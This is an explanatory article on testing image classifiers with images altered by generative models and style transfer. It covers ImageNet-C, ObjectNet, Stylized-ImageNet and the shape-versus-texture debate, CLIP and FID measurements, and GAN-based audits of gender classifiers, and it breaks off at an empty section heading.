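# Testing the robustness of vision models with images altered by generative models

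## How generated images are used to test a vision model

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns an answer about it. The simplest kind, an image classifier, returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "teapot". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images for which its answer matches the label people assigned. But test photographs tend to come from the same sources as the training photographs and share their regularities, such as cows on grass and plates in kitchens, so a classifier with high accuracy may still fail when conditions change. Robustness testing means altering the images in ways that should not change the answer and counting how many answers change.

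Since about 2018, researchers have made many of these altered images with generative models, which can easily put snow on a street or turn a photograph into a painting. But these models also make errors, which can look just like failures of the classifier.

### One photograph, two changes

A tester can alter a photograph of a cow in a meadow by adding a small random number to the colour values of every pixel, which makes the picture look grainy. The tester can also keep the cow and replace the meadow with a beach.

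The grain is a pixel corruption, a fixed mathematical change to an image's pixels, such as noise, blur or compression, that works the same way whatever the image shows. The beach is a semantic perturbation, a change to something nameable in the scene, such as its background, material, pose, weather or style. The animal is still a cow after either change, so grain and background are both nuisance factors, meaning properties of the image that should not affect the correct answer. What counts as a nuisance depends on the question, so the background is not one if the model is asked where the cow is standing.

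Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, gives the example of a classifier that may label a picture "cow" because of the shape of the animal's body or because of the grass. Adding noise to the picture degrades both the body and the grass, so an error is consistent with either explanation. If the grass is instead replaced with a beach and the cow stays the same, an error suggests that the classifier relied on the grass.

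That condition defines a counterfactual image, which is meant to differ from the original in only one chosen respect. Shukla takes the idea from experiments on people. In a well-known hiring study, faculty members rated résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name, John or Jennifer, and they favoured John. It is harder to change only one thing in a photograph than to change a name on a résumé. If a cow is moved from grass to a beach, the light on its flank and the shadow under it ought to change, and something has to fill the place where grass hid its hooves. Whoever or whatever makes the new picture must invent these details, and may alter the cow in the process. A confound is an unintended change that accompanies the intended one and may be the real cause of an error.

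### ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet

Most of the test sets discussed below start from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) gives its size as up to 14 million images in almost 21,000 categories. Researchers mostly use a subset with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. An annual competition ran on this subset from 2010, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) described it as the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition.

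ImageNet-C is the usual reference point for pixel corruptions. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type comes in five levels of severity, the strength of a perturbation on a stated scale, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. They defined corruption robustness as a classifier's accuracy averaged over all these corruptions,

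$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its label and $c$ a corruption drawn from the set $C$. This is an average case. It differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could tailor to one particular classifier.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's results show why a robustness figure needs a reference level. They divided each network's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and multiplied by 100. ResNet-50, a common network at the time of the study, scored 76.7, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9 percent against 43.5). When they subtracted each network's clean error first, ResNet-50 scored 105.0, which means that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Both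 networks have long been superseded, but the distinction between total errors and errors added by corruption still holds. Most later work reports an accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the reference images minus accuracy on the altered images, in percentage points.

Pixel corruptions are practical because they follow a short, public recipe that anyone can repeat, and except at the highest severities the picture plainly still shows what it showed before. But they do not isolate each change perfectly. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with added Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The weather effects are also unrealistic in some ways. For example, an algorithm draws the fog as a cloudy texture that does not thicken with distance as real fog does.

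The obvious way to get real changes of background or pose is to photograph them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) did this on a large scale for *ObjectNet*, paying workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations for the object, with an animated box on the screen as a guide. The random assignment broke the usual link between object and setting.

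The 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photographs for ObjectNet, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. The faults they found included pictures of a screen instead of an object (23 percent) and pictures with wrong backgrounds, faces or private information (10 percent together). At about a minute and a half per object and 10 dollars an hour, the wages come to roughly 24,000 dollars if every submitted picture took the average time, which is not much for a dataset of this size. Conceiving the dataset and building the app took three years, according to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*. The method also limits what a tester can study, and ObjectNet contains no cows or snow, for example. The team began with 420 household objects and ended with 313, after dropping things that were rare, confusing, dangerous, private, alive or too heavy to move.

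Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 did 40 to 45 percent worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. Researchers dispute how much of this drop came from pose, viewpoint and background. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objected that Barbu and colleagues had given the classifiers whole cluttered scenes with several objects in them, when a fair test of recognition would use only the part of the image inside a box around the object. Barbu and colleagues, however, had described the objects as mostly centred and many of the backgrounds as not especially cluttered. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, pointed out that the workers' photographs differ from ImageNet's in general, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a rotated chair from the effect of a different kind of photograph. ObjectNet also has no matching photograph of the same chair upright in the same light for comparison.

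Computer graphics can supply pairs of images that differ in one respect, since a rendering program can redraw a scene with one setting changed. But someone must build a three-dimensional model for each class, and conventional rendering handles effects like snow badly, as Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench*. Generative models could produce such pairs without the modelling work.

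### How a generator makes an image

"Generator" here means the model that makes or edits the test images, as distinct from the model being tested. Two families of generator matter most, along with style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates which are which. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two better, and adjusts the generator to make the discriminator err more often. After training, the generator alone can convert any code into an image in a single pass. Similar codes give similar images. A tester can therefore look for a direction among the codes that corresponds to one visible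 property, such as the colour of a coat, and move along it to change that property.

A diffusion model works in many small steps. Li and colleagues summarise the mathematics. In training, one takes a photograph $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ rises, so the photograph is almost intact at early steps and almost gone at late ones. A neural network is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy picture $x_t$ and the step number. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats. Dünkel and colleagues used 100 such steps. Text can steer the process because a separate network converts a written prompt into numbers that affect the noise prediction. Each noise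 prediction also implies an estimate of the finished picture, so a tester can measure some property of that estimate partway through and adjust the next step to increase or decrease that property.

### Three ways to obtain a test image

The most direct way is to generate from text. The tester asks for "A picture of a cow" and then for "A picture of a cow in heavy snow", and compares a classifier's answers on the two sets. This needs no photographs and scales to any class that the generator can draw. Its weakness is control. Even from the same starting noise, the longer prompt may produce a different cow, in another pose and at another distance. (Dünkel and colleagues reduced this problem with small add-on weights that turn the snow up gradually.)

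A tester who wants to start from a particular photograph needs inversion, which means finding the generator's internal code for it. For a GAN, this code is the list of numbers from which the network would generate the photograph. For a diffusion model, it is usually the starting noise, sometimes with other settings. The tester then runs the generator from the same code with one thing changed, commonly a phrase in a caption. *LANCE* (2023) makes its test images this way, using null-text inversion, which adjusts the numbers representing an empty prompt until the generator closely reproduces the photograph. The copy is not exact. Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the image, and the compression loses fine detail before any editing starts.

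The third way avoids rebuilding the object at all. Given an object mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object, the generator replaces only the region outside it. Li and colleagues do this inside the diffusion process. After each step they overwrite the object's region with the real object, carrying the amount of noise that suits that step:

$$x_{t-1}=M\odot x^{\text{object}}+(1-M)\odot x^{\text{background}}_{t-1},$$

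where $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Since this happens at every step, the background can adapt to the object as it forms, which plain cutting and pasting does not allow. The cow's own pixels end up almost as the camera recorded them. That is strong protection for label preservation, the requirement that the edited image still shows the class given by its label. The price is that somebody must draw the masks, and that a tester cannot change the object's colour or material in this way. The cow on the beach also keeps the light of the meadow.

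### CLIP and FID

Two measuring tools appear in nearly all this work. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, scores how well an image matches a text. It has one network for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector. Training on pairs of images and captions from the web pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed the others apart. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

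$$\cos\big(\text{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(I),\ \text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(\text{"A picture of a cow"})\big).$$

CLIP can play three roles in these tests. Researchers often test it as a classifier by scoring an image against a sentence for each class and taking the best match. They also use it to filter out generated images that match their class name poorly. Some versions of Stable Diffusion also use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt. Combining these roles in a single study is a concern because CLIP's errors may then affect the generated images, the selection and the result.

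Filtering with CLIP can also make a vision model look more robust than it is. Dünkel and colleagues checked a CLIP filter against images that people had labelled by hand. The filter removed 90 percent of the images that no longer showed their original class, but also 36 percent of those that still did. Many of the 36 percent were difficult images, so the accuracy drop measured on the remaining images was too small.

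FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares whole sets of images. One passes both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the internal features that it computes for each image. One then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those features, and calculates

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

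A lower FID means that the generated images are closer to the real ones. Dünkel and colleagues generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion and plain prompts, and measured an FID of 33.8 against the real ImageNet photographs. After they fitted the prompts' embeddings to each class, the FID fell to 27.1 and a ResNet-50's accuracy on the pictures rose from 68 to 74 percent. The pictures had no added snow or change of style, so the six-point difference came entirely from how the generator drew ordinary objects.

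FID says nothing about any single picture, however. If one cow in twenty had turned into a bison, the averages might hardly move.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Suppose that a classifier does worse on edited photographs than on the originals. Some of the loss may have nothing to do with the edit, since passing a photograph through a generator changes it slightly in any case. To measure this, a tester can run a reconstruction control: the same images go through the generator without any intended change, and the classifier answers on those as well. The total then splits in two:

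$$\text{total drop}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{originals}}-A_{\text{reconstructions}})}_{\text{cost of the generator alone}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{reconstructions}}-A_{\text{edits}})}_{\text{drop on editing}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. As algebra this is trivial, since the middle quantity cancels. Its use is that it forces the tester to measure the middle quantity. The cost of the generator alone can be small (Li and colleagues found 1.97 points for a ResNet-50), but it varies with the generator and with the classifier, and nobody can know it without running the control. With images generated from text there is no original to reconstruct. The nearest substitute is a set made from the plain prompt, and the first bracket then compares different pictures, which makes it much harder to interpret.

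The drop in performance after editing includes the effects of at least three things besides the beach or the snow.

Some edits remove or change the labelled object. A generator told to add heavy snow may cover the cow or turn it into something with horns and a mane. The result is an out-of-class image, a generated image that no longer shows the class it is labelled with, and a classifier that correctly answers "bison" is marked wrong. The reconstruction control does not catch this, because the cow is still there when the image is reconstructed without the edit. The control also misses confounds. Snow in the training photographs tends to appear with other things, such as dusk, distance or a different breed, and the generator may add these too. Dünkel and colleagues concede that failures on their own benchmark "cannot always be solely attributed to the targeted nuisance concept". Some artifacts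 also appear only when an image is edited. In reconstruction, the generator works from a code that fits the picture well, but an edit moves it away from that code, and it may then leave a seam around the cow or smear the texture of its coat.

For out-of-class images, at least, a correction is possible. Let $e$ be their share of the edited set, which people can estimate by inspecting a sample. Then

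$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)\,A_{\text{valid}}+e\,A_{\text{out-of-class}} .$$

$A_{\text{valid}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on images that still show their labeled class, and $A_{\text{out-of-class}}$ is how often it predicts the original label on images that no longer do. $A_{\text{out-of-class}}$ can be above zero because a classifier that relies on the background may still predict "cow" when the image no longer contains one, and that prediction counts as correct.

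In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 photographs of cows. The classifier is right on 90 percent of the originals, 88 percent of the reconstructions and 73 percent of the versions with snow. The generator alone accounts for 2 points of the 17-point drop, and editing for the other 15. People then inspect the snowy pictures and find that 100 of them no longer show a cow. The classifier had answered "cow" on 10 of those and on 720 of the 900 valid ones, and the tester had counted all 730 answers as correct. Accuracy on the valid images is therefore 80 percent, and the drop from editing shrinks from 15 points to 8. This assumes that the 900 photographs behind the valid edits were no easier or harder than the other 100; a careful tester would recompute the accuracy on reconstructions for those 900 alone. The remaining 8 points still combine the effect of snow with that of any confounds and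 editing artifacts, and separating them requires either people to inspect the pictures or a second experiment.

Out-of-class images also distort comparisons between models. In the invented example, where 10 percent of the images are out of class and accuracy on them is 10 percent, the classifier that is right on 80 percent of valid snowy images has a measured accuracy of 73 percent. A better classifier that is right on 95 percent of valid images would measure 86.5 percent, so the 15-point gap between them shrinks to 13.5. The better a classifier is on valid images, the more points it loses to out-of-class ones. The weaker classifier loses 7 points and the better one 8.5, while a classifier that made no errors on valid images would lose 9 and score 91 percent.

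## Stylized-ImageNet: swapping an object's texture

One of the first widely used semantic tests gave objects the wrong surface, such as elephant skin on a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to decide between two accounts of how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. A CNN slides small filters over an image, and each layer combines the patterns the previous layer detected. The usual account is that the layers build up from edges to parts, such as wheels, and then to the shape of a whole car. The rival account is that the network relies mostly on local surface patterns, such as fur, and hardly uses the overall shape.

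The rival account already had some support from BagNet-9, a version of ResNet-50 in which no feature depends on more than a 9-by-9-pixel patch. BagNet-9 therefore cannot learn how distant parts fit together, but its top five predictions included the correct ImageNet class for 70 percent of images.

Geirhos and colleagues removed the texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes or line drawings, and the CNNs recognized the objects much less accurately than people did. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have done badly only because the new images differed from their training data. The team therefore wanted images with rich texture, in which the texture matched one class and the shape matched another.

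### How AdaIN repaints a photograph

They made the pictures with style transfer. For their larger dataset they used adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. AdaIN takes the content from a photograph $c$ and the style from a painting $s$.

First, an encoder $f$, made up of the early layers of an existing CNN, converts each picture into a stack of feature maps. Each map records how strongly one pattern, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, occurs at each place in the picture.

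AdaIN then rescales each of the photograph's maps so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's corresponding map:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\left(\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)+\mu(y).$$

Here $x$ is the photograph's map, $y$ is the painting's, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across the whole picture. Suppose the photograph's brushstroke map has the value 3 on the cat and 1 on the background, each filling half the picture. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, the values become 14 and 6. Brushstrokes are now strong everywhere, as in the painting, but still stronger on the cat than around it, so the photograph's layout is preserved.

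Finally, a decoder $g$ turns the rescaled maps back into pixels. A setting $\alpha$ controls the severity:

$$T(c,s,\alpha)=g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c)+\alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(f(c),f(s))\big).$$

At $\alpha=1$ the picture takes on the full style, and at $\alpha=0$ the decoder approximately reconstructs the photograph. Testing at $\alpha=0$ is therefore an easy way to measure how much the encoder and decoder alone affect accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues stylized their dataset at $\alpha=1$, and their accuracy tables have no row for $\alpha=0$, so the accuracy lost to the encoder and decoder can't be separated from the effect of the lost texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) later used $\alpha$ to vary the degree of stylization, and reports results at three levels on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

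### A training set and a test set

Stylized-ImageNet was made by running AdaIN once on every ImageNet photograph, each time with a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur repainted this way keeps the label "lemur". The painting doesn't belong to any ImageNet class, so the new texture doesn't help predict the label, and a network trained on these pictures has to rely on other features.

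In the cue-conflict images, by contrast, the texture also belongs to an object class, usually a different one from the shape's. Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread over 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock and oven. They kept only source pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. They then made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded the 80 whose two categories matched from the analysis.

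For these test images they used an older, slower style-transfer method, which adjusts the pixels repeatedly until the style statistics match. That way, a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on the test merely because it had trained on AdaIN images. The older method was too slow for the training set. Huang and Belongie timed it at about 14 seconds per small image, compared with 0.027 seconds for AdaIN. At those speeds, stylizing ImageNet's 1.2 million training images on one graphics processor would take over six months with the older method and about nine hours with AdaIN.

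### Shape bias in people and in the networks of 2018

Ten people sorted the cue-conflict images into the 16 categories. Each image appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. The instructions favoured neither cue and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

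Shape bias is the number of shape decisions divided by the number of shape and texture decisions together:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 200 images and answers with the shape's class for 30 of them, the texture's class for 90, and some other class for 80. Shape bias excludes those last 80 answers, so the network's shape bias is $30/(30+90)$, or 25 percent.

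People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. AlexNet scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

Style transfer itself might have favoured texture, so Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images without it, by cutting a texture picture to the outline of an object. People again preferred shape. The networks still preferred texture, but less strongly than before, which suggests that some of their earlier preference came from style transfer. However, the team warns that these cut-outs separate shape from texture less clearly.

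Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. The authors concluded that the preference for texture came from the ImageNet data, not from the network's design. To check that stylization removes local information, they also trained BagNet-9, which sees only tiny patches of an image. It reached 10 percent top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet after training on it, while ResNet-50 reached 79 percent.

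Noise and blur could not have revealed this difference between networks, because they degrade fur and outline together. On a cat with elephant skin, the wrong answer "elephant" suggests that the network relied on texture, while "oven" matches neither texture nor shape. On ImageNet-C, the set of pixel corruptions described above, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained only on stylized images have almost the same average error relative to AlexNet, 76.7 and 77.3, although their shape biases are 22 and 81 percent. The averages don't show that stylized training helped against noise and hurt against most kinds of blur. A network trained on both datasets did better, at 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues credited this kind of gain to shape, but later work suggests that training on stylized images can improve robustness whether or not shape bias is the cause.

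### Preference, reliance and damaged pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a forced choice measures which of two conflicting cues wins, not how much a classifier needs either of them. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur agree. A network might follow texture when the two conflict and still recognise the cat with its fur smoothed away.

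The score also doesn't show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that names 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80 and 20 percent. Studies also differ in how they average the score. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) normally reports the median of the scores for each category, which can differ from the score over all images.

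Other objections concern the pictures. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. The texture sources also contain shapes. Geirhos and colleagues made their "bottle texture" from photographs of many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising the shape of the small bottles. Repainting can also destroy the contours of the original object. Kim and colleagues show a picture of a bear repainted with a clock texture, in which the bear is no longer visible. This is a failure of label preservation, yet an answer of "clock" still counts as a preference for texture in the formula for shape bias.

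Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to classify cue-conflict images and the team's own images, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. ImageNet-trained CNNs, choosing among all their classes, named the shape on 4 percent of the images and the texture on 21 percent. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice to preselected classes, the figures rose to 20 and 30 percent. The formula turns these averages into a shape bias of 16 percent with the full list and 40 percent with the short one, so the measured bias depends heavily on which answers are allowed.

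The figure for people may also be too high. Participants answered by clicking on icons showing object silhouettes, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that this made them more likely to choose by shape when they were unsure.

It is also unclear what kind of shape a high score reflects. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test from photographs and two scrambled versions of each, which keep the local patterns but lose the overall arrangement. The task is to pick the odd one out. People were right 85.5 percent of the time, an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4 percent, and the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images 52.6 percent. That last network had apparently learned to ignore style without learning much about how the parts of an object fit together. However, the odd one out is also the only real photograph, so traces of the scrambling could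 give the answer away.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in each of 800 ImageNet photographs, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept. They disrupted global shape by cutting the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to grey. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that people and some of the 12 models kept.

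| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, with a ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them, whereas each of a CNN's filters covers a small area. The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and almost three quarters when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on small shapes, and that the 2018 result may have reflected this dependence. Better training reduced it considerably without a change of architecture. However, they chose most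 of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the results describe performance on easy pictures.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether shuffling 36 pieces and smoothing a surface are equally strong changes. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, made this the basis of a direct reply. They computed a fixed set of simple image features and measured how well these separate the 16 categories, as the ratio $J$ of the scatter between categories to the scatter within them. The damage that a change does is then

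$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}},$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. They compared blur, which suppresses texture, with a smooth warping of the picture, which suppresses shape, at similar values of this index. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur. Jiang and colleagues read this as stronger reliance on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

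The reply leaves the question open, partly because it changed the tools as well as the scale. Blur also removes fine contours. When Burgert and colleagues checked their filters, blur preserved 66 percent on a combined measure of shape, and the edge-keeping filter preserved 80 percent. Warping bends an animal's outline but may leave small shapes, such as its eye, recognizable. A network that depends on small shapes could therefore produce either result. Both experiments fit the view that CNNs depend heavily on fine local detail, and much of the dispute is over whether to call that detail texture or shape.

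### Large vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the cue-conflict images to a range of these models, including GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and several versions of LLaVA, and asked which of the 16 categories best described each picture. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent, compared with 22 percent for ResNet-50 and 96 percent for people.

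Shape bias also depended partly on how the question was worded. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 percent, with little change in accuracy, by asking for either the shape or the texture. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the scores should not be assumed to apply to them.

Kim and colleagues (2026) tested large image models on both the old cue-conflict images and a replacement set, which shows shape and texture in separate images and is scored by where the correct label ranks among all possible answers. Two of three OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP, had no statistically significant preference on the cue-conflict images, but all three preferred shape on the new set. An ordinary ResNet-50 went from a 77 percent preference for texture to 49 percent, which is effectively no preference. The shapes in the new set come from classes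 such as clocks and hourglasses and the textures from others such as strawberries and brain coral, so the measured balance between shape and texture depends partly on which classes Kim and colleagues picked.

### From elephant-skinned cats to photographs

A network that mistakes a cat with elephant skin for an elephant will not necessarily fail on ordinary photographs. Some evidence comes from the 2018 study, in which Geirhos and colleagues used their networks as the starting point for an object detector, which has to locate objects in ordinary photographs. The detector scored 70.7 on a common measure of precision with the standard ResNet-50 and 70.6 with the network trained only on stylized images, so that network's shape bias of 81 percent brought no gain. The score rose to 74.0 when the network had trained on stylized and ordinary images together, and to 75.1 after further training on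 ordinary ones, but those networks had also seen more pictures, so shape bias may not explain the improvement.

The ImageNet-E tests use edited photographs to examine whether stylized training helps when an object shrinks or its background changes. ImageNet-D later used a diffusion model to give objects unusual textures.

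## Tests made with GANs, and how often people reject them

A tester can use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn a head or lengthen someone's hair, which style transfer cannot do because it changes only surfaces. The tester moves the image's code along the direction for an attribute such as pose or hair length. A program can also search the codes for pictures that the tested model gets wrong. Such searches easily find apparent failures, but people who were shown the pictures judged that many no longer matched their labels.

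### Finding the direction for an attribute

No single number in a GAN's code stands for hair length, so a tester first has to find out which combination of numbers does. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did this with ratings from people. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN that had learned to draw portraits from photographs on Flickr, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to rate each face for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length. For each attribute $j$ they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the rating from the code $z$:

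$$s_j(z)=\langle n_j,z\rangle+b_j .$$

The vector $n_j$ is the direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest. Adding a multiple of the hair vector to a face's code should give the same face with longer hair. Head pose works the same way, as does any other attribute that people can rate from a picture. (The team applied the formula to a second code, which StyleGAN2 computes from the random one, because attributes separate better there.)

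In practice the directions are entangled, meaning that a move along one changes several attributes. When Balakrishnan and colleagues shortened the hair of generated faces, the faces also became more masculine. This is probably because short hair and male faces often occur together in the training photographs, so a GAN learns to generate them together, and the hair vector points partly towards "male". A step of size $t$ along a direction $v$ changes the score of attribute $k$ by $t\langle n_k,v\rangle$, which is zero only if $v$ is perpendicular to $n_k$.

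Suppose the vectors for long hair and for a feminine face both have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6. A step of length 1 along the hair vector then raises the hair score by 1 and the femininity score by 0.6. Subtracting the shared part gives the direction $v=n_{\text{hair}}-0.6\,n_{\text{fem}}$, which leaves the femininity score unchanged, since $0.6-0.6=0$. The code has to move a quarter further along $v$ to raise the hair score by the same amount. Balakrishnan and colleagues did the equivalent for all their attributes together, and the unwanted change of gender disappeared in the examples they show.

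This correction works only for attributes that people rated, and only as far as the linear formula describes them. When the team lengthened a man's hair, a beard often appeared too, even though facial hair was rated. Earrings, which were not rated, tended to appear when the team changed a dark-skinned man into a woman.

### An audit of gender classifiers

The team built these directions to re-examine a well-known finding. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. The photographs showed members of six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. Few of the men have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. A program that treats short hair as a sign of a man would therefore fail mostly on dark-skinned women,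 even if it ignored skin colour.

Balakrishnan and colleagues made matched faces to separate the effects of hair length and skin colour. They took 1,000 random codes and moved each to a point where the formulas for skin colour, hair length and gender all gave a neutral value. From each one they generated eight versions of a face, one for every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because all eight start from the same code, most other features stay roughly the same.

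Five workers rated each of the 8,000 pictures on seven attributes and on how fake it looked. The study treated these ratings, rather than the generator's settings, as the truth. In one set of eight, for example, people saw a man where the generator had been set to draw a woman. The team discarded pictures that looked fake, and those whose skin colour, hair length or gender fell in an ambiguous middle range. That left 5,713 pictures, or 5,335 after the team also removed children and teenagers to match the parliamentarians. The study needed 520,000 ratings in all, which cost about 6,200 dollars at 1.2 cents each.

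The ratings also allow a statistical correction for entanglement. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a classifier errs on a picture from the attributes people saw in it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j x_j .$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if the picture has attribute $j$, such as a beard, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates the effect of that attribute when the other rated attributes stay the same. If the generator adds beards along with long hair, the beard term can account for the part of the change that comes from the beards.

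The audit covered two ResNet-50 classifiers that the team had trained on public face datasets, not the commercial programs. On the parliamentary photographs, both showed the familiar pattern of doing significantly worse on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, errors depended on gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age, while skin colour had a negligible effect. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair, which tests using noise or blur could not have shown.

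The audit with parliamentary photographs suggests that developers should add dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the audit with generated faces suggests adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races. The study did not test the explanation directly by retraining a classifier with either addition.

The finding about skin colour is less secure than the one about hair. Earrings may help a classifier to recognise a woman, and the generator tended to add them to dark-skinned women, which could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. The regression could not correct for this because nobody had rated earrings. There is also no reconstruction control, since the faces have no originals. The test compares generated faces with each other, so any loss of accuracy from generation would cancel out if it were the same for every group, but not if the generator produced some groups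 less well or with less variety. StyleGAN2 tends to produce Caucasian-looking faces unless a tester steers it elsewhere, and Balakrishnan and colleagues had no way to measure which kinds of face it could not produce. Whatever the cause, both classifiers still made more errors on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended this combination of generated faces and human ratings to face recognition, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

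### Prompts in place of raters

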